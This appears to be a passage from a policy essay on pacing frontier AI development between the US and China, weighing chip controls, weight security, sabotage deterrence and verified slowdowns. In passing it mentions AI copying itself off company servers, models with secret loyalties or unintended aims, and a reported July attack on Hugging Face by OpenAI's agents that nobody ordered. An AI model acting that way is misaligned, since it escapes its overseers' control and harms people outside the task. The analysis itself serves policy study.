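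Much of this fits what he wrote in January. He already wanted to use chip controls to build a lead and then use that lead to develop AI more carefully, and he still insists that China must not overtake the United States. But in January he expected only a "slight moderation" in speed and was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except perhaps on biological weapons. By September he wanted to use much more of the lead for careful development and to bring authoritarian governments into an agreement.

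A lead of six or seven months over China looks too short to allow a delay of one or two years. The plan could still work without an agreement if tighter chip controls lengthened the lead, or if slower American progress also slowed the Chinese laboratories that learn from it. The size of either effect is uncertain, so the plan depends more on China's cooperation than Amodei's January essay did.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to who would set the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead benefits if everyone slows down. This is a good reason to have governments set the limits, though it doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea.

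In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government is too slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, a Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's strategy still undermines its aim. Anthropic builds the most advanced AI it can partly so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but its success also gives them a reason to go faster.

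### Measures that affect both dangers

Most proposals were designed with one danger in mind, but they affect the other as well.

| Measure | Chance that a malicious state comes first | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Lower for a few years | Lower only if the leader uses the time |
| Protecting model weights | Lower | Somewhat lower |
| Safeguards against coups | Lower at home, unchanged abroad | Somewhat lower |
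| Sharing safety research | Little changed | Lower for everyone, including tyrants |
| Threats of sabotage | Lower while they work | Lower at first, then uncertain |
| A verified slowdown by both countries | Lower unless somebody cheats | Much lower |

Amodei accepts that chip controls can delay China by only a few years, because China will eventually make its own advanced chips. The main objection to the controls is that they also make China more afraid of an American victory. In the race model, a policy that doubled both the leader's advantage and the follower's enmity would make nobody safer. Chinese suspicion is already strong. Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the September proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Washington has also sent mixed signals by tightening some of its chip rules and loosening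 others.

Protecting model weights makes it easier for a leader to slow down. If a rival can steal the model at any time, every month the leader spends on safety tests gives the rival another month to try. Some of the same protections would also make it harder for an AI to copy itself to computers outside the company. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, with level five able to stop a state's best-funded operations. Most estimates put AI companies at level two or three, and raising them to four or five would take much longer than a few months. But stronger security usually means more secrecy and less outside scrutiny. A rival that can't steal the leader's model may also feel more threatened and turn to sabotage.

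Safeguards against coups would limit how much power one person could gain through AI. Amodei fears a drone army that only a handful of people could operate, and suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants companies to promise that no individual can use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Inspectors who look for a model's secret loyalty to its owner might also find aims that nobody gave it, so this work helps with both dangers. But presidents and chief executives would have to accept limits on their own power, and a dictatorship would not adopt such limits.

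Sharing safety research with a rival is in a state's own interest, since a loss of control over AGI in Beijing could kill people in Washington. Rendall and colleagues compare it with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This made a rogue officer less dangerous, but it also strengthened the Soviet government's control over its weapons. Alignment research could similarly strengthen a tyrant's control over AGI. It therefore seems wiser to share ways of isolating a model during tests than methods of choosing its goals. Even sharing everything would reduce the total harm, except at very high values of *k*.

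*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to gaining a decisive advantage, its rivals would sabotage the project, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each country would expect this, so none would try to gain such an advantage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics by arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threats stable.

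The main objection is that such threats could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to become much harder to hack or infiltrate, which might leave missiles as the only credible threat. A government could also bomb the wrong building because it misjudged what its rival was doing there. As training methods and chips improve, dangerous projects may eventually stop needing large data centres that are easy to find. Deterrence might still provide more time, but it would give each country a reason to train its AI to fight the other, which would be bad for safety.

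A verified slowdown by the United States and China would do the most to reduce both dangers, because neither country would have to risk falling behind in order to be careful. It would require inspectors to check the large data centres in both countries, and penalties severe enough to deter cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find many proposals for verification but few for enforcement, beyond obvious ones such as economic sanctions. A country that cheated successfully might gain everything the agreement was meant to deny it, and a dictatorship could probably hide a project more easily than a democracy could. An international authority strong enough to catch every cheat would itself be dangerous if a tyrant took it over.

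The two governments are still far from such an agreement. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to hold talks, which Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November.

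The incident channel could be useful even without limits on development. Hugging Face announced the July attack before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have suspected the American government. A quick, believable explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation for an attack that nobody had ordered. The channel would not slow either country down, and it would work only if the developer had noticed what its agents were doing.
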